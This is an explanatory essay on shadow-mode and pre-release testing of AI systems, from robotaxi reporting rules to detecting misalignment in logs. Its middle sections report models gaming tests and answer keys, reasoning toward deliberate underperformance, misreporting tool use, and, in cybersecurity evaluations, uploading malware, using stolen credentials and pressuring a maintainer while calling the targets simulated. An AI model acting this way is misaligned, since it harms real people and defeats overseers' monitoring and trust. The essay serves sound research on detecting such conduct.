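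On 28 April 2026 the California DMV adopted rules that dropped disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed precautionary and routine takeovers with real failures. The agency made the change while revising its proposals, after the industry had collectively opposed expanding the reports.

The agency says the old reports covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, but the definition in the old regulation was narrower. Schwall and colleagues also treated California's definition as narrower than their own. If some companies reported routine takeovers and others didn't, their counts weren't comparable.

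California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the replacement measures for test cars.

| Measure | What a company has to report |
|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the automated system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisations | Each time a car without a driver gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it |
| Hard braking | Each time the software cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second, slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more |
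| Collisions | Crashes in California that meet the federal reporting criteria |
| Police notices | Each notice from an officer alleging that a car in autonomous mode broke a traffic law |
| Miles | The distance each car drove in autonomous mode |

Companies have to report failures, immobilisations, hard braking and miles every month, starting 120 days after the rules took effect. They must report the time, place and cause of each system failure, even if their simulations predict that nothing would have happened, so a company can't use its own assumptions about other drivers to remove failures from the record.

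The new rules also cover more of the driving the public encounters. According to the Assembly's paper, all these measures except hard braking apply to commercial service as well as testing. California Legislature records show that an earlier bill, AB 3061, would have extended disengagement reporting to commercial service, but the governor vetoed it.

In *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025), the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagement reports, but it called the new definition of a system failure "entirely subjective". It also pointed out that almost no streets in the city, apart from freeways, have speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more. The hard-braking reports will therefore miss most driving near pedestrians and cyclists. Even where the reports apply, hard braking can be a good response to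 a sudden hazard or the result of driving too fast towards one.

San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) was also concerned that independent researchers would have less public data. Its letter, *Feedback on Proposed Regulations for the Testing and Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), asked the DMV to publish everything it collected and to keep disengagement rates among its main measures. The final rules let companies redact confidential business information if they justify doing so.

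The definition of a system failure creates a more serious gap for someone looking for model error. In Waymo's four right-turn cases, the software slowed, signalled and would have turned, with no sign that anything was broken. A company could reasonably conclude that a similar takeover today involved no malfunction and leave it out of its report. The old definition would have included it if safety required the driver to step in. The new reports may therefore contain fewer irrelevant takeovers, but they could also omit those in which working software made a bad decision.

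### Tesla's shadow mode

Tesla's fleet is large enough to compare software with ordinary drivers on a larger scale than any test programme could. In its letter to the DMV about testing in 2017, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla said the fleet consisted of hundreds of thousands of customers' cars. It used billions of miles of data from those cars to compare its self-driving features with both the drivers and its existing Autopilot driver-assistance system. Tesla reported no disengagements in California that year because it had not tested any cars there in autonomous mode.

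In an earlier description from Teslarati, the cars log when Autopilot would have acted and compare that with what the driver did. Such a log can show unnecessary braking, because if the software would have braked but the driver didn't and nothing happened, braking was probably not needed to avoid a crash. But the log would omit hazards that the driver noticed and the software missed, because the software would not have acted. Tesla's later description is broader and might include these cases, although the log still wouldn't show what would have happened if the software had been driving.

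Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, once told reporters that shadow data could show regulators a material improvement over manual driving. Tesla has published a different kind of safety evidence in *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting its request for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that drives while a person watches. Tesla describes none of the dashboard's eight studies as a shadow comparison. In North America, cars using the system had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on road type, than Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features.

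Those figures describe the software and a supervising driver together, so they reflect the collisions that the driver prevented. Drivers also choose when to use the system. If they switch it off in heavy snow, those difficult miles count as manual driving. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies don't control for weather, traffic, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that this could bias the comparison.

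Outsiders can't use these results to check the shadow mode. Tesla appears not to have published how large a difference in steering or speed counts as a divergence, which moments the cars send back, or how often it concluded that the driver was wrong. Without the total number of situations compared, even a large collection of cases in which the software would have avoided a crash can't show that it drives better, because the collection might leave out crashes the software would have caused.

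Outsiders have instead relied on disengagements reported by volunteers. Electrek put the average for several versions of the system in 2025 at just over 500 miles between critical disengagements. Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, has said the system needs to match the distance human drivers cover between collisions, about 700,000 miles, before it can drive unsupervised. The two figures measure different things, because some critical disengagements would not have ended in a collision. Volunteers may also drive on different roads from other owners and disagree about which disengagements are critical.

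### Telling model error from driver error and driving style

| Record | Model error | Driver error | Style or risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of takeovers | Weak evidence, since the software might have coped | Leaves out hazards that the driver failed to notice | Can change the number greatly without any change in the software |
| Takeovers with simulation | Good evidence if contact follows under a range of plausible reactions | Can reveal a takeover that made things worse | Likely where the simulated car keeps a safe distance but the driver still intervened |
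| System-failure reports | Good evidence of malfunctions, weaker for bad decisions by working software | Almost none | Little, unless companies interpret "failure" differently |
| Hard-braking reports | Ambiguous without the events that led up to the braking | Little about the safety driver, because the software braked | May reflect how cautiously the company has set the software |
| Shadow log | Suggestive where the driver avoided a hazard that the software missed | Suggestive where the driver crashed and the software would have braked sooner | Visible as a steady difference in speed or following distance |

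A driver can be right to take over even when the takeover turns out to be unnecessary. By the threshold formula used for medical decisions, if a collision is 999 times as bad as a needless takeover, the driver should take over whenever the risk of a collision exceeds 1 in 1,000. Most of that driver's takeovers could be unnecessary even if every one was sensible. Firm A's 98 takeovers that prevented nothing could therefore reflect good supervision.

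To measure differences in risk tolerance, a company can randomly assign its safety drivers to cars with the same software and similar routes. If one driver intervenes five times as often as another, the software can't be the reason. The company can then replay both drivers' takeovers in simulation and compare their actual collisions to see whether the more cautious driver is preventing more collisions or intervening more often in situations the software would have handled.

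A shadow log is also harder to interpret when human drivers break the law. Tesla has asked European regulators to let its system exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to keep up with traffic. Tesla sampled 708 cases in which the system exceeded the limit, and in 98% of the high-speed ones the car was no faster than the median surrounding vehicle. Tesla also says the system learns by imitating good human driving. A comparison with human drivers could therefore show close agreement while both were speeding. Whether that is a shared error or acceptable driving depends on whether the agreed objective is to obey the limit or to keep up with traffic.

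## Looking for misalignment in the record

Misalignment is a systematic tendency, so an analyst has to look for it across many cases. A model that closes one insurance claim too early could have made an ordinary mistake. Fifty early closures could also be mistakes, or the result of a different decision threshold. They are more suspicious if they occur mainly where closing a claim early would raise the model's measured score.

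### Divergences that favour the model's score

Many models learn from a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what their developers want. The proxy and the real goal usually favour the same decision. If a model has learned to pursue the proxy, its errors should cluster in the cases where the two favour different decisions.

Suppose an insurer wants to settle every claim correctly, but its developers trained a model to close as many claims as possible within seven days. In shadow mode, the model decides whether to close each claim or send an inspector. Reviewers later identify 500 claims that needed an inspector. When the decision was due, half of these claims could still have met the seven-day target and the other half had already missed it.

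| Claims that needed an inspector | Model would have closed | Staff closed |
|---|---|---|
| Could still meet the target (250) | 50 (20%) | 12 (5%) |
| Had already missed the target (250) | 10 (4%) | 10 (4%) |

All the model's errors in this table are in the same direction, but that alone is weak evidence of misalignment, because a model that gave heavy weight to the cost of needless inspections would also close too many claims. But it would probably do so whether or not the target could still be met, so a difference in thresholds doesn't easily explain the jump from 4% to 20%. Older claims might be more complicated and get more careful treatment, but then the staff's decisions should show a similar gap.

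The analyst should choose this comparison before seeing the results, because anyone who splits a log in 20 arbitrary ways can expect about one split to look significant at the 5% level by chance.

A language model's written reasoning sometimes shows directly that a score influenced its answer. Anthropic searched the training records of Claude Mythos 5, one of its 2026 models, for episodes in which the model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. These made up about 2% of episodes late in training. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check. In another 15.5%, it guessed at the answer key. In one excerpt, it concluded that the correct answer was 7, then gave 6 because it thought the key probably listed 6. A log without the reasoning would have recorded this as a simple error.

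Grouping divergences by reason can also reveal a fault that looks trivial in each case. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models read ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, diagnose what the assistant had done wrong, and sort the diagnoses into themes. The assistant was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. In one of these conversations, it ended eight replies in a row by asking whether to continue when it could have taken the obvious next step, a fault that would seem minor in a single reply.

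No user reacts to the model's output in a shadow run, so the team can't start from user reactions as this search did. It can still sort the reasons that reviewers write down. If 30 of 40 model errors involve skipping a check that would have taken time, that pattern is a much better lead than the error rate alone.

### Changing one feature of a case

A pattern in the log is only a correlation, but the team can test it by rerunning cases with one feature changed. For the insurance model, an analyst could change only the dates on five-day-old claims to make them nine days old, and see whether the model now sends an inspector. For a credit model, the analyst might change the applicant's nationality. With a language model, the analyst needs to run each version several times.

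Researchers at OpenAI used a change of this kind to study "metagaming", their term for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task itself. In one version, they told a model in training that scoring above a threshold on a test would block its deployment, and in another that scoring below the threshold would. As training went on, the model reasoned more and more about being in an evaluation, but only in the version where a high score would block deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. The questions were otherwise the same, so a general habit of mentioning evaluations can't explain the difference.

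Some of the most thorough tests of this kind followed incidents in 2026 in which models acted on real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic found four such incidents, involving seven runs. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository and used stolen credentials to enter a company's database, while repeatedly describing the internet as a simulation in its reasoning.

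Anthropic tested whether this description explained the conduct by rerunning the model from points in the original record with the evidence edited. Just before the model committed to its plan, clearer signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. With or without these signs, it went on acting outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs. When a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model did not upload the software by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

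Claude Opus 4.7 responded differently. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic still considered the model's original conduct reckless, but a wrong assumption about permission explains more of Opus 4.7's behaviour than a wrong assumption about the simulation explains of Mythos 5's. Adding such clues is a practical way to apply Google DeepMind's distinction between mistakes and misalignment, because if a model acted wrongly for lack of a fact, supplying that fact should change its decision.

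These reruns began partway through a record, so the model may have been continuing what it had already started. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. A shadow log of single decisions would not show that decline.

### Comparing stated reasons with decisions

If a model gives reasons, the team can check whether its decisions follow from them. For instance, an analyst could show the insurance model the facts of a claim and ask only whether it needs an inspector. If the model answers yes but closes the same claim when processing a queue, a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the error.

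The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar discrepancy after an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

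Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed this run with simulated tools. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. Then they either asked the model about the situation or let it continue. After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when allowed to continue, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

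The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument the model made about whether the maintainer was real. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack therefore acceptable. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding tools, which many human programmers also have. Careless reasoning would presumably have produced some errors in the other direction. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

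Anthropic reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had seen during its own incident, one output at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said so about only 1%.

A model's answers about itself are still weak evidence on their own. Anthropic found that the wording of a question could change the answer, and that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when told that its operators wouldn't read the reply, compared with 13% otherwise. Inconsistency between a model's answers and its actions is more informative than its answers or written reasoning taken at face value.

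A plausible explanation can also mislead a reviewer. In the Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not, because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. People reviewing a shadow log may be just as easy to persuade, so they should score each decision before they read the model's explanation.

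### Problems that produce no divergence

The insurance model's fault might produce no divergences if the staff were also chasing the seven-day target.

A model can also make the right decision for a reason that won't apply later. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, so this measure doesn't distinguish them. But in its written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack and stopped mostly because of practical obstacles, so it might behave worse without them.

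Even the reasons a model gives may stop being informative. In one of OpenAI's tests, which gives a model an incentive to falsify a log, the o3 model took misaligned actions in 95.2% of samples late in one stage of training but in 0.7% by the time OpenAI released it. Reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI's researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest or had learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight.

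A model can misbehave in some ways only if it has an opportunity that the logged cases never provide. If a lending agent can't transfer money in shadow mode, the run gives no evidence about how it would use that ability. Anthropic had run many cybersecurity evaluations before its incidents, but none had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the environment was real or simulated. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. A team can add invented cases that offer such opportunities, although a model may recognise them as tests.

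### How much a clean record rules out

If a serious kind of misconduct occurs in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A record of *n* cases with no such misconduct therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the true rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

If 10,000 cases show no misbehaviour, the 95% upper bound on the model's misbehaviour rate is 0.03%, so it could still misbehave 300 times in a million cases. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean cases, or about 82 years in a department with 100 cases a day. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to show that a behaviour with a rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

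The real bound is often weaker than this.

- A case is clean only if somebody has checked it. If reviewers looked at 400 of the 10,000, and chose them at random, the bound is 3/400, or 0.75%.
- If reviewers would recognise the misconduct only half the time, the bound doubles.
- If the 10,000 decisions concern 500 patients and the misconduct depends on the patient, the bound is closer to 3/500.
- If new kinds of case arrive after launch, the bound doesn't apply to them.

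Even when serious cases are in the log, reviewers may not reach them. Suppose 2 of 500 divergences are serious and the team reviews 100 at random. The chance of missing both is (400/500) × (399/499), or 64%, so the chance of seeing at least one is 36%. The team would have to review 388 of the 500 to raise that chance to 95%.

Choosing which cases to review, rather than sampling at random, helps if the team has a good idea of where to look. Suppose 150 of the 500 divergences favour the model's score. If both serious cases are among them, reviewing 100 of the 150 gives an 89% chance of seeing at least one, but if both are among the other 350, it gives no chance. Reviewing 70 from the suspicious group and 30 from the rest would give a 72% chance if the team is right and 16% if it is wrong. Splitting the review this way seems reasonable despite the lower chance when the team is right, because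 it doesn't rely entirely on a guess.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest published attempt to find rare misconduct by replaying real work is OpenAI's deployment simulation, from June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. A new model then wrote the next reply, which no user saw.

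This resembles a shadow run, but it uses recorded cases and doesn't compare the replies with human decisions. Another language model checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, hiding uncertainty or producing disallowed sexual content. OpenAI uses the results to forecast how often each kind will occur after release, and can check the forecast against real traffic. A team with a conventional shadow log could grade it the same way, which would also cover cases where the model and the human agreed.

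The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much more accurate than others.

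| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast in the table would have been valuable because it predicted that lying about tools would triple. But the method also predicted that fabrication would halve, and fabrication rose instead.

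"Calculator hacking" means using a web browsing tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. OpenAI describes it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its developers score it. The answer may well be correct, so a comparison of final answers could miss the behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that an automated audit of simulated replies would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast was 21 times too low.

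To trace errors like this, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation on its own past conversations and compared the results with what it had done in real use. Any gap had to come from the replay system, because the model and the conversations were the same. Such gaps accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay system, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A team with a model already in live use can check its shadow system the same way before trusting its results for a new model.

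The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts chosen because they caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). With so few cases, the 95% interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from about 64% to nearly 100%. Its accuracy was 84% when the researchers included behaviours that the difficult prompts don't cover.

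The preregistered tests, whose rules the researchers had published in advance, gave a more mixed result. The main hypothesis was that the simulation would predict rates more accurately than assuming each rate stayed the same as for the previous model. The simulation had the smaller error for 11 of 20 behaviours but was no better on average, so the hypothesis failed. It did predict more accurately than the difficult prompts (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in those forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result shouldn't count as confirmatory. As they had predicted, they found no new kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4's real traffic, although this assumes their audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least 10 times.

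The forecasts also weren't made entirely before release. Williams and colleagues filed a first set on 6 March 2026 and replaced it on 20 April, after GPT-5.4 was in use but before they had looked at the outcomes.

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs at that rate has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 200,000. At the same rate, a service that sent 100 million messages a day would still produce 500 instances daily. This limit applies to fairly ordinary misconduct in a chat service, and a hospital or bank will usually have far fewer cases.

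Agents are harder to simulate, because dummy tools that only record requests give them nothing to act on. OpenAI instead used a language model to generate realistic tool responses, and tested this on about 120,000 records of its employees' coding agents. With a basic setup, another model picked the simulated record as the real one in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original record, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

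Old chat records are a poor substitute for this. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were useful for ordinary chat, but their errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work than for the other kinds.

### Whether the model knows that it is in a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Shadow mode should reduce this problem because the cases are real. To measure evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify records as real use or evaluation. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. They labelled between 98.9% and 100% of conventional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

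While writing its replies, GPT-5.2 also rarely mentioned being in an alignment test in real conversations (0.018%) or simulated ones (0.007%), compared with 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming. This is encouraging, but the model was continuing conversations it had written itself. A new model continues its predecessor's text and might notice the difference in style. Newer models may also be better at spotting such clues.

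A constructed test can be realistic too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup whose runs the tested models couldn't reliably distinguish from real deployment. In a shadow run, the main danger is that the system adds clues that the model's decisions won't take effect, such as a field named "shadow", a tool that never returns anything, or a customer who never replies. The team can check for this by giving a model some of the logged inputs and asking whether its decisions will take effect. If it guesses correctly more often than chance, an engineer should look for the clue.

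### When the model thinks its actions have no effect

A model in shadow mode would be correct to think that its decisions have no real consequences. This belief may make it less careful, whereas believing that its alignment is being tested may make it more careful. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measured the two beliefs separately, since the first could make a model look more dangerous than it is and the second could make it look safer.

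There is some evidence that models act worse when they describe their surroundings as fake. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. In every harmful run, the model treated at least some of what it encountered as fake. The newer models drew that conclusion less often and were less likely to do harm when they drew it. Because the setting was a simulation, some of these conclusions may have been reasonable.

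In the edited reruns, by contrast, Mythos 5's conduct hardly changed when it became more willing to say that the target might be real. Its stated belief may even have been partly a result of its plan. Anthropic paused the original record at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after committing to upload the software, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. Much later, around the time of the upload, it almost never did, despite having seen more evidence that the systems were real. In July, Anthropic initially said that the models attacked because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation as too confident.

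A belief that nothing is at stake probably affects how some models behave, but a model's claim to hold that belief doesn't excuse what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model's output includes a claim that it is in a simulation, and reviewers of shadow logs should do the same.

Good conduct is also hard to interpret. In UK AISI's challenges, Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5. But they also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned the possibility in only 2% of runs, so the researchers couldn't say how much of the improvement came from better alignment. GPT-6 Astra posed a different problem because it said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

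A team can look for such effects by giving a model the same cases twice, once with a note that its decisions will take effect and once with a note that they will only be logged. The system blocks the decisions from taking effect both times. If the decisions differ, the shadow record is a poor guide to how the model would act in live use. If they match, the model may act the same way whether or not its decisions take effect, or it may not have treated the note as true.

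### When the model is better than the people

As models improve, human decisions become less useful for finding the models' faults. Suppose a model is wrong in 1% of 10,000 yes-or-no cases and the staff in 10%, with independent errors. The model and the staff disagree in 1,080 cases. The staff are wrong in 990 of these and the model in 90, so reviewers must read an average of 12 disagreements to find one model error.

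The reviewers also make mistakes. If they are right 90% of the time, they will identify 81 of the 90 model errors but also mark the model wrong in 99 cases where it was right. More than half of the 180 supposed model errors would then be mistakes by the reviewers, and a pattern among them could reflect the reviewers' habits. Requiring two reviewers to agree would reduce the 99 wrongly marked cases to about 10 if the reviewers' mistakes were independent, which is unlikely on the hardest cases.

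Language models can help with some of this review. Sheahan found that more capable models were better at detecting misconduct and sometimes identified problems the users apparently hadn't noticed. But if the reviewing model makes the same error as the model it reviews, a person who can't assess the original decision may not be able to catch it.

Some of the earlier tests don't require anyone to know the right decision. An analyst who changes only the date on a claim doesn't need to be an expert on damaged roofs to see that a closing target shouldn't affect the model's decision. A non-expert can also notice that the model recommends an inspector when asked directly but not when working through a queue. These tests would miss a model that applied the same wrong standard everywhere. Finding this fault would take later evidence, such as a roof that leaks after the model would have closed the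 claim.

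## What changes when the model's decisions take effect, and how to proceed

In a shadow run, the staff's decision determines what happens to a claim. If the model would have closed the claim but the staff send an inspector, the roof gets repaired, and the model's next input describes a repaired roof. This is open-loop testing, in which the model's decisions don't affect its later inputs, as they would in closed-loop testing.

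The difference matters most when decisions follow one another. The AI Clinician suggests doses for every four-hour block, so a three-day stay produces 18 suggestions. In shadow mode, each suggestion is based on the patient's condition after the doctors' doses. The log therefore contains no information about how a patient would respond to two of the AI's doses in a row.

### How small errors compound

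Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) worked out how severe this problem can become in imitation learning, which trains a model to copy an expert's actions. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, they consider a model that makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations an expert reaches. Over *T* steps on its own, the model can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes.

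1. While the model is in situations the expert would have reached, it makes a mistake at each step with probability ε. A shadow run can measure this rate.
2. The first mistake may take the model into a situation the expert would have avoided, so its training included few examples like it.
3. In the worst case, the model never gets back on track, and every later decision is wrong too.
4. A first mistake therefore costs about *T*/2 mistakes on average, depending on how early it comes. With about *T*ε chances of a first mistake, the expected total is roughly *T*²ε/2, which is within the bound.

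With an error rate of 1%, the expected number of mistakes is:

| Decisions in a row | If the model recovers at once | If it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37 |

A shadow log can't show which column is more accurate. A dose that is slightly too high may wear off before the next decision, while a bad decision in a software project can ruin all the work that depends on it.

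Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, is to let the model act, ask the expert for the right action in each situation the model reaches, and retrain the model on those answers as well. If the expert could recover from the model's mistakes within a few steps, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that even this approach doesn't help on some tasks, but *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method. DAgger requires situations produced by the model's own actions, so a team has to get them from a simulator or from supervised use.

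### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Driving researchers can test the same software in open loop and in closed loop, where its decisions take effect. The traditional open-loop score is the distance between the path the software plans and the path a human drove. By 2024, researchers had good reason to distrust this score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the top open-loop entry in a 2023 competition drove poorly in closed-loop tests. A 2024 study found that a simple network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road, could match the best open-loop scores on a popular benchmark.

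Results from later benchmarks are more mixed. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five systems, and the one with the largest open-loop error also performed worst in closed-loop driving. But VAD, which had the smallest open-loop error, performed worse there than UniAD, which completed 47% of its routes successfully.

Wang and colleagues compared published scores for seven systems and found no reliable link between distance from the human path and closed-loop performance. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven and the second-worst driving score. (The paper gives a rank correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs it lists yield about −0.14. A good predictor would be close to −1.)

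A different kind of open-loop score correlated much better with driving performance in simulation. NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded traffic, scores a planned path on whether it would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress over the next four seconds. Across eight systems, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving scores on Bench2Drive, a simulator in which other vehicles react. With so few systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98.

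Even so, the open-loop ranking put some systems in the wrong order. SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and ranked third overall on NAVSIM but fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for driving too slowly, which is doubtful because they also say that the version of the driving score they used counts slow driving separately. They also suggest, more plausibly, that a very cautious car loses little in recorded traffic but may never find a gap to enter in live traffic.

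Reckless driving can also look better in an open-loop test, because when the software cuts in front of another car, that car continues along its recorded path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in which other road users react.

A team running a shadow-mode comparison in another field can apply the idea behind NAVSIM by scoring a decision on its probable effects rather than its distance from the human's decision. For example, a dose 20% above the doctor's may be harmless for one patient and dangerous for another.

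### Conversations and software agents

A chatbot's reply affects what the user types next. In a shadow run, the new model answers the first message, but the user sees and responds to only the existing system's reply. If the new model's answers are slightly vaguer, users might need two more messages to solve their problem, and the log wouldn't include those messages. *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing*, a post on tianpan.co, describes a team that releases a model after a good shadow run and sees results collapse within a day. The post gives no data, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it happens.

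It suggests showing the new model's replies to a very small share of real users, or having another language model play the user for several turns. It also advises measuring whether users complete their task, since two replies that look equally good can lead to different outcomes.

Software agents have the same problem over longer sequences. Suppose an agent in shadow mode proposes deleting a configuration file, but the human engineer edits it instead. The file is still there at the next step, so the agent never faces the consequences of deleting it. Running the agent in a copy of the system where its commands take effect would show whether it notices the mistake, repairs it or hides it. Such a copy also tests how a model behaves when continuing its own earlier work, a condition that made Mythos 5 much less responsive to a reminder of its permitted targets.

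### How people respond to the model

Once a model's decisions take effect, the people affected may change their behaviour. If a credit model gives higher scores to applicants who have lived at one address for three years, brokers may soon tell their clients to say that they have. If pedestrians learn that a robotaxi always stops, more of them may step in front of it. Neither change can happen in shadow mode, because the model's decisions don't affect anyone outside the team.

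The model can also change the outcomes used to check it. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withhold aggressive treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies. The prediction will count as correct even if treatment would have saved the patient. Accuracy after release can therefore improve while care gets worse.

The model may also be used on different cases after release. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. Only an echocardiogram can confirm the disease, so researchers know the answer only for patients whose doctors ordered one. To find missed cases, a hospital would run the model on everyone with an electrocardiogram, and a smaller share of these patients have the disease. Suppose the model catches 80% of ill patients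 and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. Then 77% of its alerts are correct if 30% of patients have the disease, but only 30% are correct if 5% have it.

A shadow run hides the model's output from staff, so it also can't show whether they would follow its advice too readily or stop reading it. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) conclude that running an AI silently can test its speed, reliability and accuracy on new cases, but not whether it saves pathologists time, changes their decisions or helps patients.

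### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested what happens when a judge sees an algorithm's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. In each case, the judge chose between releasing the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and setting cash bail. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

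About half the cases, chosen at random, came with the assessment. The researchers could work out the recommendation for every case, so the cases without the assessment served as a shadow run, while the others tested assisted use.

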